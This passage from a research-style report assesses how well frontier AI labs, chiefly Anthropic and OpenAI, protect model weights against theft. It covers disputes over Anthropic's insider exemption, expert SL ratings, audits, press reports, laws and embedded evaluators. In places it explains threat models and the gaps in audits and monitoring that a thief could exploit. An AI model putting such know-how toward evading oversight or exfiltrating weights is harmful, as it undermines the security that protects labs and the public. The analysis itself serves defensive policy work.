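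AWS's *Nitro System security in context* adds that the company strictly controls who enters its data centres. Those controls should keep out most strangers, but AWS itself runs them. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), published in the month of the dispute, again examines whether AWS employees could reach customers' content, this time by reviewing the design of an AWS service for running customers' software.

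The commenter offered Nitro as an example of what any competent provider does. Google and Microsoft may well have comparable systems, but a review of Amazon's design cannot establish that. To judge whether the theft would work, an outsider would need to know which machines hold Claude's weights at each provider, whether the weights are ever unencrypted in memory that a device could read, and who checks the access logs. Clinton refused to discuss partnerships, which ruled out public answers to all of these questions. Habryka accepted that publishing such details could help attackers but remained sceptical of an assurance he could not check.

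### Would a provider try?

Habryka estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such work, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The second figure covers attempts against any competing developer, so it is not an estimate of the chance that someone would steal Claude.

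It is also unclear whether the two estimates should be multiplied. If the 6 per cent already accounts for whether a company has a capable team, it should be used alone. If it doesn't, and the two estimates are independent, the chance of an attempt by a capable team is about 3 per cent. Either way, the chance of a successful theft is lower, because some attempts would fail.

The 50 per cent figure does not quite fit the confidence of his title. If Anthropic breaks its promise only when a capable team exists, his 75 per cent confidence in his reading of the policy and his 50 per cent for the team give a probability of about 38 per cent, assuming they are independent, which is too low for "probably". He could reply that a company can hire such a team, and that a developer with a serious weakness is poorly protected whether or not anyone can currently exploit it. This seems the better reading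 of a promise to be "highly protected", but it makes the 50 per cent irrelevant to compliance.

On Twitter, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the damage to the company would far exceed any gain. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company had broken the law for what he thought was a smaller gain. He also said a theft might be profitable if, for example, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights made that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10 per cent.

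The expected gain is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft breaks even if getting caught would cost 30 per cent of that value. With a 50 per cent chance, the break-even cost falls to 6 per cent. The case for theft depends heavily on secrecy, which is hard to keep when an executive needs help from technicians, hackers and the researchers who would use the stolen model. The calculation leaves out prison, which the executives would face while shareholders kept most of the gain. All three companies also sell access to Claude, and discovery would put that business at risk.

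These considerations make 6 per cent look somewhat high for 2025, though not absurd. Habryka himself expected the temptation to grow as models became more valuable. No document could have settled the question, because even the providers' executives could report only what they intended at the time. His forecast covered the year to November 2026, and no such attempt appears to have become public, but that was the most likely outcome under both his estimate and Hodak's.

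### Outsiders who break into a provider

Miles Brundage's concern about the Microsoft deal had prompted Habryka to publish, and Habryka added a postscript about attackers who do not work for a provider. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's capabilities could now reach Claude's weights there. He said he was really not confident of these claims, and he gave no evidence for the comparison beyond general reputation. Russian hackers have stolen Microsoft executives' emails, but that only weakly supports the comparison.

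The argument about insiders does not help Anthropic if a criminal gang breaks into a Microsoft data centre. Such a gang is within the scope of ASL-3 on all three readings of the word, and Clinton's public comment means Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against it. This route also doesn't require an executive to risk prison. It probably matters more for estimating the risk of theft, though the participants in the exchange discussed it far less than the motives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic itself warned about this route in August 2026, citing providers with less mature security.

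### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Karnofsky promised to argue for clarifying or revising the policy in its next version. He also concluded that such policies should probably contain less specific detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will make the most sense.

The February 2026 rewrite followed this second idea. In the notes on its policy page, Anthropic describes each revision up to May 2026, including small changes to terminology, but doesn't mention a definition of "insider" or the staff of cloud providers. Its Risk Report of the same month kept the test of access to systems, the wording Karnofsky could not explain, rather than adopting his narrower test of authorised access to the weights themselves.

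## Informal judgements by staff, former staff and outside experts

Habryka and Karnofsky argued about what Anthropic had promised, but neither rated the company on RAND's scale. A few other people have publicly estimated how the labs rate. Until the press reports of December 2026, these personal estimates were almost the only ratings outsiders had.

### Estimates since 2024

Jeffrey Ladish gave an early estimate in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and by the time of the talk ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous uses of AI. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few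 advanced labs might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

Two later estimates come from outside analysts. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post published after Anthropic narrowed its standard in May 2025, includes a guess that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. The same analyst thought Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 was credible, although the company had not justified it. In *Closing the AI Security Gap* (May 2026), Bearman called the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. He writes the newsletter *The Attack Surface* (2026) with two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

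| Date | Who | Estimate | Access to the labs | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (history) | Ladish | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Worked at Anthropic until 2022 | Runs a non-profit that warns about AI |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3 | Works with labs through the task force | Wants support for SL5 |
| After May 2025 | Outside analyst | OpenAI slightly above SL2; DeepMind's claim of SL2 credible | None stated | Criticises the labs' safety claims |
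| May 2026 | Bearman | Broadly SL3, with some measures nearer SL4 | None stated; cites public documents | Argues for stronger controls |

All four consider the labs' security inadequate, so if their interests affect their ratings, the ratings are probably too low. But Thiergart may also feel some pressure to rate the labs higher, because her task force needs their cooperation.

The ratings rose slowly, from below SL3 in 2024 to about SL3 in 2026, but they are hard to compare because they come from different people who don't all mean the same thing by a level. Ladish spoke before RAND published its full study and relied on a ten-page interim report. He described SL4 partly as protection against less capable states, whereas RAND defines it as protection against the standard operations of leading states. Attackers have also become stronger since 2024, so a lab may have had to improve considerably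 just to keep the same rating.

Some of the observations behind the ratings are more useful than the ratings. Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. RAND's list for SL3 includes central, restricted storage, so her observation supports her view that many labs had not reached SL3. But she did not say which labs or models she meant, and a small research model on a laptop matters much less than a frontier model.

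Bearman gives evidence both for and against Anthropic's security being strong. The company lets only approved software run, which RAND requires at SL4, and its cap on outgoing data is a step towards another SL4 measure, though it works through the network and not in hardware. However, in March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic had intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Bearman thinks the company's recent lapses demonstrate "a low baseline security posture", but he doesn't explain how he weighed them against the stronger controls to arrive at SL3. A single rating can't show whether a company has both advanced defences and careless habits.

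### Gladstone's interviews and the missing Chinese model

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an inquiry it coordinated with the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) reported the findings in June 2024, so they are dated. Jeremie Harris, the firm's chief executive, described staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. The firm also heard of people running experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision.

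Gladstone would not say which lab had which problem, because it wanted to protect its sources. This is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the stories describe one careless company or most of the industry. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

Edouard Harris, the firm's technology chief, recounted a conversation in which a security official at one lab reportedly told an AI worker that the lab was not worried about Chinese theft because it had seen no Chinese models that resembled its work. The story passed through several people before it reached the newspaper, so the official may have said something more careful. But other people could easily make the same argument, so its flaw is worth explaining.

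The official assumed that a thief would soon release a recognisably similar model. But an intelligence service could keep the stolen model to itself, and a company that received stolen weights could retrain the model until the resemblance was hard to see. Stolen insights would be even harder to detect, because they might only make a Chinese model somewhat better or cheaper, which would look like ordinary progress.

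Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone in China has stolen a lab's model. Suppose also that a similar Chinese model has a 15 per cent chance of appearing within a year if the theft happened, and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't, because Chinese developers make progress of their own. If no such model appears in that year, the probability of theft falls only to 19 per cent. If one does appear, the probability rises to 27 per cent. Chinese developers have since released strong models, which by the official's logic would now be a reason to suspect theft. It is a weak reason, because published research, distillation and the developers' own work could all explain the resemblance.

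Gladstone took the opposite view to the official, and Edouard Harris stated it just as confidently. He said that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis". The Washington Times reported no specific case to support this. Harris may have meant code and techniques rather than weights, or known of incidents he could not disclose. Gladstone was right that the official's argument was bad, but this does not show that a theft had taken place. The State Department said that the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might use.

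Ladish also said in early 2024 that he expected state hackers had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies. As a reason to think such thefts stay hidden, he said that most of the targets named in leaked NSA records had never appeared in public reports of attacks. This is better reasoning than the official's because it starts from what a capable state did. But not every target was necessarily hacked, and the records concern state hacking in general, so they support little more than a suspicion about AI labs.

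### How confidence at Anthropic changed

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 prompted two accounts of what its staff had believed about stopping state attackers. Habryka gave one in an online reply to Karnofsky. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him, at events and in conversation, that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hacking and would pause if it couldn't. He says he told them that this couldn't be done and that Anthropic would change its requirements before it had to meet them. By his account, almost all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, who they said thought the company was on track.

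This is one side's recollection of private conversations, and the claim about Clinton is second-hand. Written evidence supports part of it. In 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in a public discussion that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear, and that the security conditions could trigger one on their own. His comment shows that at least one employee publicly presented the commitment as firm, but not that anyone thought the security work was on schedule.

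The other account is Karnofsky's own, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic. He takes responsibility for having emphasised the security of weights. He still considers it extremely important, but writes that he has "a better sense today of just how difficult it is" against the strongest attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years models would reach the capabilities that called for state-proof security. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or limited the use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

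But when he first promoted such policies in 2023, he already thought that state-proof security was out of reach if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought companies could agree that it was desirable, start work, and eventually "figure something out". An outsider who took the published commitment as a sign of confidence would therefore have been wrong about at least one person who promoted the idea.

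Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the existing ASL-3 standard required. According to Karnofsky, some believed it meant stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its cap on outgoing data. Two employees who said the company was on track for ASL-3 could therefore have meant very different things.

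Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's protections were on track to be strong enough, because the old policy could otherwise have forced a pause. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. His account helps justify the policy rewrite he led, so he had a reason to stress the pressure. It is still a rare first-hand report of how a security commitment can affect the people who judge whether the company is meeting it.

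If Habryka is right, people outside Anthropic also came to trust the commitment. He describes telling people who wanted America to beat China in AI that China would steal the weights, and they replied that this couldn't be right because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. They took the promise as evidence that someone competent had checked whether it was feasible. Another participant in the discussion, who had talked to funders and policy researchers about SL5 around early 2025, had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue SL5. The effect may have been strongest among the people Habryka knew, who mostly did not work in security.

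### When a judgement deserves weight

Someone's position in a company is only a rough guide to how much they know about its security. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, but said during the dispute about cloud providers that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. An engineer who looks after one group of servers may know those servers very well but nothing about the others. To judge how much first-hand knowledge an estimate is based on, a reader needs to know which systems the speaker has worked on and when.

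80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) collects podcast clips, many from older interviews. A reader who dates every opinion to 2025 could mistake a view about much earlier systems for a current one.

Rating a lab's security requires knowing both its defences and what attackers can do, because a security level compares the two. Lab engineers know the defences, while former intelligence officers understand what a state can do. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more". Few people know both the defences and the attackers, and classification rules make it hard for the two groups to share what they know.

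Experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a security chief who has never seen a theft can't easily tell whether the defences worked or a thief went unnoticed. Red-team exercises provide some of this feedback, so someone who has predicted the results of several and then watched them has a better basis for an opinion than someone with as many years in the job who hasn't.

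Past accuracy is useful evidence when the earlier prediction was about a similar question. Habryka correctly predicted that Anthropic would weaken its requirements for state-level security before it had to meet them. This is evidence that he is a good judge of how companies treat expensive promises. It is weaker evidence that he can estimate the abilities of an intelligence agency, and he describes his own security background as amateur. Karnofsky worried in February 2026 that the focus on weights had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. The two accidental disclosures that Bearman lists came a month later, which makes the warning more credible but doesn't prove that the focus on weights caused them.

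An estimate is much more useful if it includes a specific attacker and a probability. Two experts may agree that a lab is at SL3 even though one thinks a standard state operation would have a 30 per cent chance of stealing its weights within a year and the other thinks the chance is 90 per cent. None of the four ratings in the table comes with a probability, so readers can't tell whether the speakers disagree in this way.

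### How one estimate can look like several

Similar ratings are stronger evidence if the speakers reached them separately. All the ratings use RAND's levels, so if RAND set its requirements too low, the ratings are probably all too high.

Some of these sources are more closely connected. Ladish had talked to two of RAND's authors and said they had influenced his thinking a lot, though he stressed that he was not speaking for them. His talk is also a source for the claim that SL5 is about five years away, but he took that figure from RAND, so the two sources provide only one estimate. RAND had suggested that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, and Ladish said he did not know enough to judge whether that was true.

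The most recent ratings are probably not independent either. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully" at SL3, The Free Press Journal reports. She is also research director at IAPS, according to newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek report on the same story. Bearman works there too. Rosen has studied both companies' security practices and may have evidence that Bearman lacks, but colleagues at a small institute are likely to discuss the subject and read the same documents.

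People also drop the speaker's doubts when they repeat an estimate. Ladish offered an informed guess and said companies might vary quite a bit, but an automatic summary on his talk's page states without qualification that most labs "are only at Security Level 2-3". He also discussed the security of model weights with Filan in the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, so a reader collecting expert opinions could easily count him twice.

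A standard formula shows how much shared sources matter. If n equally accurate experts give estimates, and r is the correlation between their errors, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent experts. With no correlation, five experts count as five. If r is 0.8, they count as about 1.2. Adding another 95 experts of the same kind raises this only to about 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of lab security, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but the lesson doesn't depend on the exact figure. One equally accurate person with separate evidence, such as the leader of a red team, would add far more than those 95.

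### Asking experts more systematically

Structured elicitation collects expert judgements in a form that others can compare and check. The organisers typically put a precise question to a varied panel and collect the first answers privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. The experts then see each other's reasons and answer again. RAND's 2024 study had some of these features, but its experts also commented on draft scores, which may have biased their answers towards the drafts.

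For example, the organisers could ask each expert for the probability that a standard state operation with 100 people and $10 million would succeed in copying a particular company's most capable model if it spent all of 2027 trying. This wording fixes the attacker, the asset and the period, so differences between the answers would be disagreements about security. A separate question could cover algorithmic insights.

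AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, splits RAND's levels into separate sets for weights and algorithmic secrets, and defines them partly by how often attackers succeed in stealing each. In the scenario, the leading developer reaches SL5 for both by December 2027 because AI systems do much of the security work. Karnofsky thinks state-proof security is implausible on nearly the same timescale without a pause. Because these views concern a specific period, later events can show which was closer, which isn't possible with a remark that labs are roughly at level 3.

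Researchers have used the method for other rare dangers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts for the probability of a human-caused epidemic, both at baseline and in 13 scenarios with different AI capabilities. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year at baseline and 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. A panel on lab security could estimate the chance of theft with a company's current defences, then with a hardware limit on outgoing data, then with far fewer people given access to the weights. Comparing the estimates would show which measures the experts thought mattered most, which RAND's experts had found hard to agree on.

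Existing surveys have come close to the subject without rating the labs:

| Survey or forecast | What it asked | What it adds on lab security |
|---|---|---|
| *Expert Survey* (May 2025) | How important and how tractable various areas of AI safety and security research are | Several kinds of security engineering are important but too hard for a two-year, $10 million programme |
| AI Risk Barometer (2026) | How national security professionals see AI timelines, thresholds and loss of control | A possible panel of people who know state attackers |
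| Metaculus question | Whether weights from any frontier lab will be stolen or leaked before 2030 | A dated question, but few forecasters |

*Expert Survey* (2025) lists access control, supply chain integrity, management of the keys that protect weights, and confidential computing among the difficult areas. This is consistent with the view that nobody can fix lab security quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show how secure any lab already is.

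*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports on the Institute for Security and Technology's AI Risk Barometer, which surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts. The institute's chief executive also leads the SL5 Task Force with Thiergart, so the institute would be well placed to ask knowledgeable people about the theft of model weights.

The third item, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system*, is a question on a public forecasting website and had only six forecasters shortly before 2025. It counts leaks as well as thefts, although a careless upload reveals little about whether a lab could stop a spy. Only thefts that become known can count, so a forecaster who was certain that a state would steal some weights and keep the theft secret should give a low probability.

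The same problem makes it hard to score a panel's answers about theft. The organisers could add questions whose answers they will learn, such as whether the next outside red team will reach the servers that hold the weights within 30 days, or how long the company's staff will take to notice the team. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with a lower score being better. If the red team succeeds, an expert who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. After dozens of such questions, the organisers could give more weight to what the better forecasters said about theft.

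A company would have to cooperate, because outsiders can't run these exercises or see the results. It could show the panel its designs and test results in confidence and let the organisers publish only the median probability and the range. A panel that had seen only public documents would know no more about the company's defences than the analysts who have already rated them.

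## Reviews, ratings and audits by outside bodies

Outside assessments of frontier developers differ most in how much the assessor could see. Some assessors read only what a company has published. Others check samples of a company's internal records. Since October 2026, a few have had desks inside Anthropic.

### Ratings from public documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the twelve companies' best practices would have scored 54 per cent.

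In the study, protection against theft counts as "containment", one of three kinds of safeguard assessed under risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment as a whole was 21 per cent. Companies are marked on what they have written down, so one with excellent defences but a vague policy would score badly, and could raise its score by publishing a more specific promise without improving its security. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

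The scores are better evidence of how far an outsider could hold a company to its commitments. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell later whether the company did what it promised. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would normally check this. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared, so its score of 34 per cent applies to a version no longer in force.

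The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. In July 2026, the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows the three highest-ranked.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
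| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ | C | C |

None of the domains is devoted to security against theft, though a company's security promises may count towards some of them. The largest domain is information sharing, where all three companies got their best grade. A developer that protected its weights extremely well but published nothing about it would do badly there. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores are not certifications.

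The index is more useful for judging promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is a reason to doubt any developer's promise to stop work until its security is good enough. But neither rating can show whether a company would survive a month-long attack by a criminal gang.

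### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test

Auditors who certify a company's security see much more than what the company publishes. An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes a system and lists the controls that protect it. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

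ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to assess its own risks, choose controls that address them, and keep reviewing both. An accredited body then issues a certificate valid for three years and returns each year for a shorter check.

These audits find real weaknesses, such as accounts that still work after an employee has left, or machines that nobody has updated. Fixing them stops many of the amateurs and lone professionals in RAND's two lowest attacker classes, and makes attacks harder for a gang. But neither standard specifies a kind of attacker that the company must be able to stop. Under ISO 27001, a company can accept the risk of an attack by a foreign intelligence service, record that decision properly, and still get its certificate. The auditors do not have to try to steal anything, or look for zero-days or employees planted by a foreign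 service.

Authorised employees are a difficult case for both standards. An auditor can confirm that a manager approved each person's access to the weights, but the approval doesn't stop anyone from misusing that access.

The company also decides which systems the audit covers. OpenAI, for example, has described its SOC 2 report as covering its API and its ChatGPT products for businesses, which are the systems its customers ask about. A developer could hold a valid report on the products it sells even if the audit excluded its research machines. SOC 2 also lets a company leave out its cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. For a model like Claude, the audit could therefore omit the physical protection of the servers, which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about.

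Auditors usually check a sample of records. If staff approved 2,000 requests for access to the weights in a year and skipped a required check on 40 of them, an auditor who examined 25 approvals at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. This is reasonable for an audit meant to find widespread neglect, but a thief needs only one bad approval. A SOC 2 report lists any exceptions the auditor finds, but companies normally show the full report only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns only that the report exists.

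### The assessments reported in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The report is about resistance to theft, which neither the public ratings nor the certificates measure directly. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company.

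The newspaper also quoted two former White House officials by name. One of them, Brianna Rosen, said the two companies' security was "well below what you need" against a highly capable state such as China. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, she said stronger protection would slow the work of refining models and have a real economic cost. Gupta reports that she wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

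Anne Neuberger, the former NSA official, said that the labs should "frankly be required to do a lot more". She saw a gap between the risks they describe in public and what they spend on security, according to newmoney. Her quoted remarks don't include a rating of her own. She is not a complete outsider to the scale, since RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study. RAND also thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic, so at least one of the companies rated had some influence on the scale.

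OpenAI told the newspaper that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems. Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and that it had invested more in recent months. HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* gives a similar account of OpenAI's reply.

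*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This needs confirmation, because Gupta, newmoney and HuffPost Greece all relay Anthropic's reply without this objection.

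The accounts of the story leave most of the facts about the assessments unsettled.

| Question | What the accounts establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessments? | RAND, if Faisal's account of Anthropic's objection is right | Reviewers differ in skill and independence |
| What could they see? | Nothing internal at Anthropic, on the same account; nothing reported for OpenAI | A reviewer without access has to rely on documents and conversations |
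| When did they make them? | No date | Defences and attackers both changed a great deal during 2026 |
| Which models and sites did they cover? | Model weights in general | A cloud provider's site may be weaker than the company's own |
| How did they reach the level? | No method | Ticking off RAND's list of measures is a different test from trying to break in |
| Did the two sources know this separately? | Nothing either way | Two people who read the same document are one source |

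The rating's value depends mostly on what the reviewers could see. If they had no inside access, the rating is another informal estimate. Bearman had reached nearly the same level in May from public documents, so a second reading of similar documents would add little. If the reviewers saw designs, access logs and the results of attempted thefts, the rating would be the best public evidence about either company.

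The rating puts both companies below SL4, and that is better supported than its suggestion that they may fall short even of SL3. Anthropic admitted in August that it could not stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop, so its place below SL4 doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment. OpenAI makes no such admission in these accounts, though Anthropic's claim about the whole industry includes OpenAI. ASL-3's exception for insiders would explain why Anthropic might fall short of SL3, but the accounts give no reason why OpenAI might. "At or just below" could even mean that one company is at SL3 and the other below it.

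The story appeared in the same week as an NSA warning that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Some news accounts treated the two stories as one. A spy who wanted those discoveries might look for research notes and code instead of weights, and RAND's rating for weights doesn't cover how well a company guards its notes.

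### Legal duties

Governments have begun to turn some of the companies' promises into duties. The table shows how far the main laws and agreements deal with theft.

| Law or agreement | What it requires about theft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A security goal, measures to meet it, and reports of serious breaches | How strong an attacker the company must stop |
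| California's SB 53 | A published description of how the company secures its weights | Any minimum level of security |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors have to examine | Whether anyone attempts a theft |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing specific; the companies promised outside auditors or evaluators | Whether the auditors look at security at all |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, each company must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Unlike ASL-3, the code doesn't explicitly exclude employees with access to the weights,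 but the company still decides how capable an insider it plans for. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text dropped the reference to SL3.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. Such requests can cover weight security, which is one of the duties. A company's reply would give the Commission more detail than the public gets, and false answers can lead to fines, but it would still be the company's own account. The Act also lets the Commission examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, though these powers are mainly for evaluating the model and don't amount to a break-in test of the company's network.

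SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, little more than 1 per cent of the estimated computing cost of training GPT-4. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies some reason to promise less, because they can violate only the commitments they have written down.

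The two laws differ on what a company must report after a theft. The EU code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, to the AI Office. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so it would probably never require one if an intelligence service copied a model and ran it quietly. The European reports go to a regulator, so they would reduce the number of thefts that companies hide from governments but might not make the public record more complete.

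The Illinois audits could go further, but their value will depend on the standard auditors apply. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company that had promised very little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which is voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

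Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work as attacking models to find harmful behaviour, assessing whether they are aligned with their developers' intentions, and testing their safeguards. None of this tests whether someone could steal a model. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators inside the company could verify whether it was keeping its safety commitments, which could include ASL-3, but that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report.

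The arrangement has a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself pays Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should do this work.

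METR's position is stronger because it takes no money from AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had started work. The team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

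METR could therefore publish something about weight security, for example if its staff learnt of an intrusion that Anthropic had kept quiet. But it seems unlikely to produce a rating. The expertise that Anthropic says evaluators need includes assessing what models can do and how tests of them go wrong, which are different skills from breaking into a network. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

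The review team's small size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive and hoped other developers would follow. Both can be right, since six people can find problems in the areas they have time to examine, but a lack of findings in the other areas isn't evidence that those areas are sound.

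Evaluators also slightly increase the risk they might assess, because each is one more person with a company laptop whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. METR keeps the evaluation team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

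### Checking security without helping a thief

The most informative details about a lab's defences are often the most useful to an attacker. A list of the exceptions to Anthropic's cap on outgoing data would let an outsider judge whether the cap works, but it would also show a thief how to get round it. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for using evaluators instead of publishing everything, and the commercial sensitivity of some information as the other. Readers who see a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which reason applies, or whether the company removed it to avoid embarrassment.

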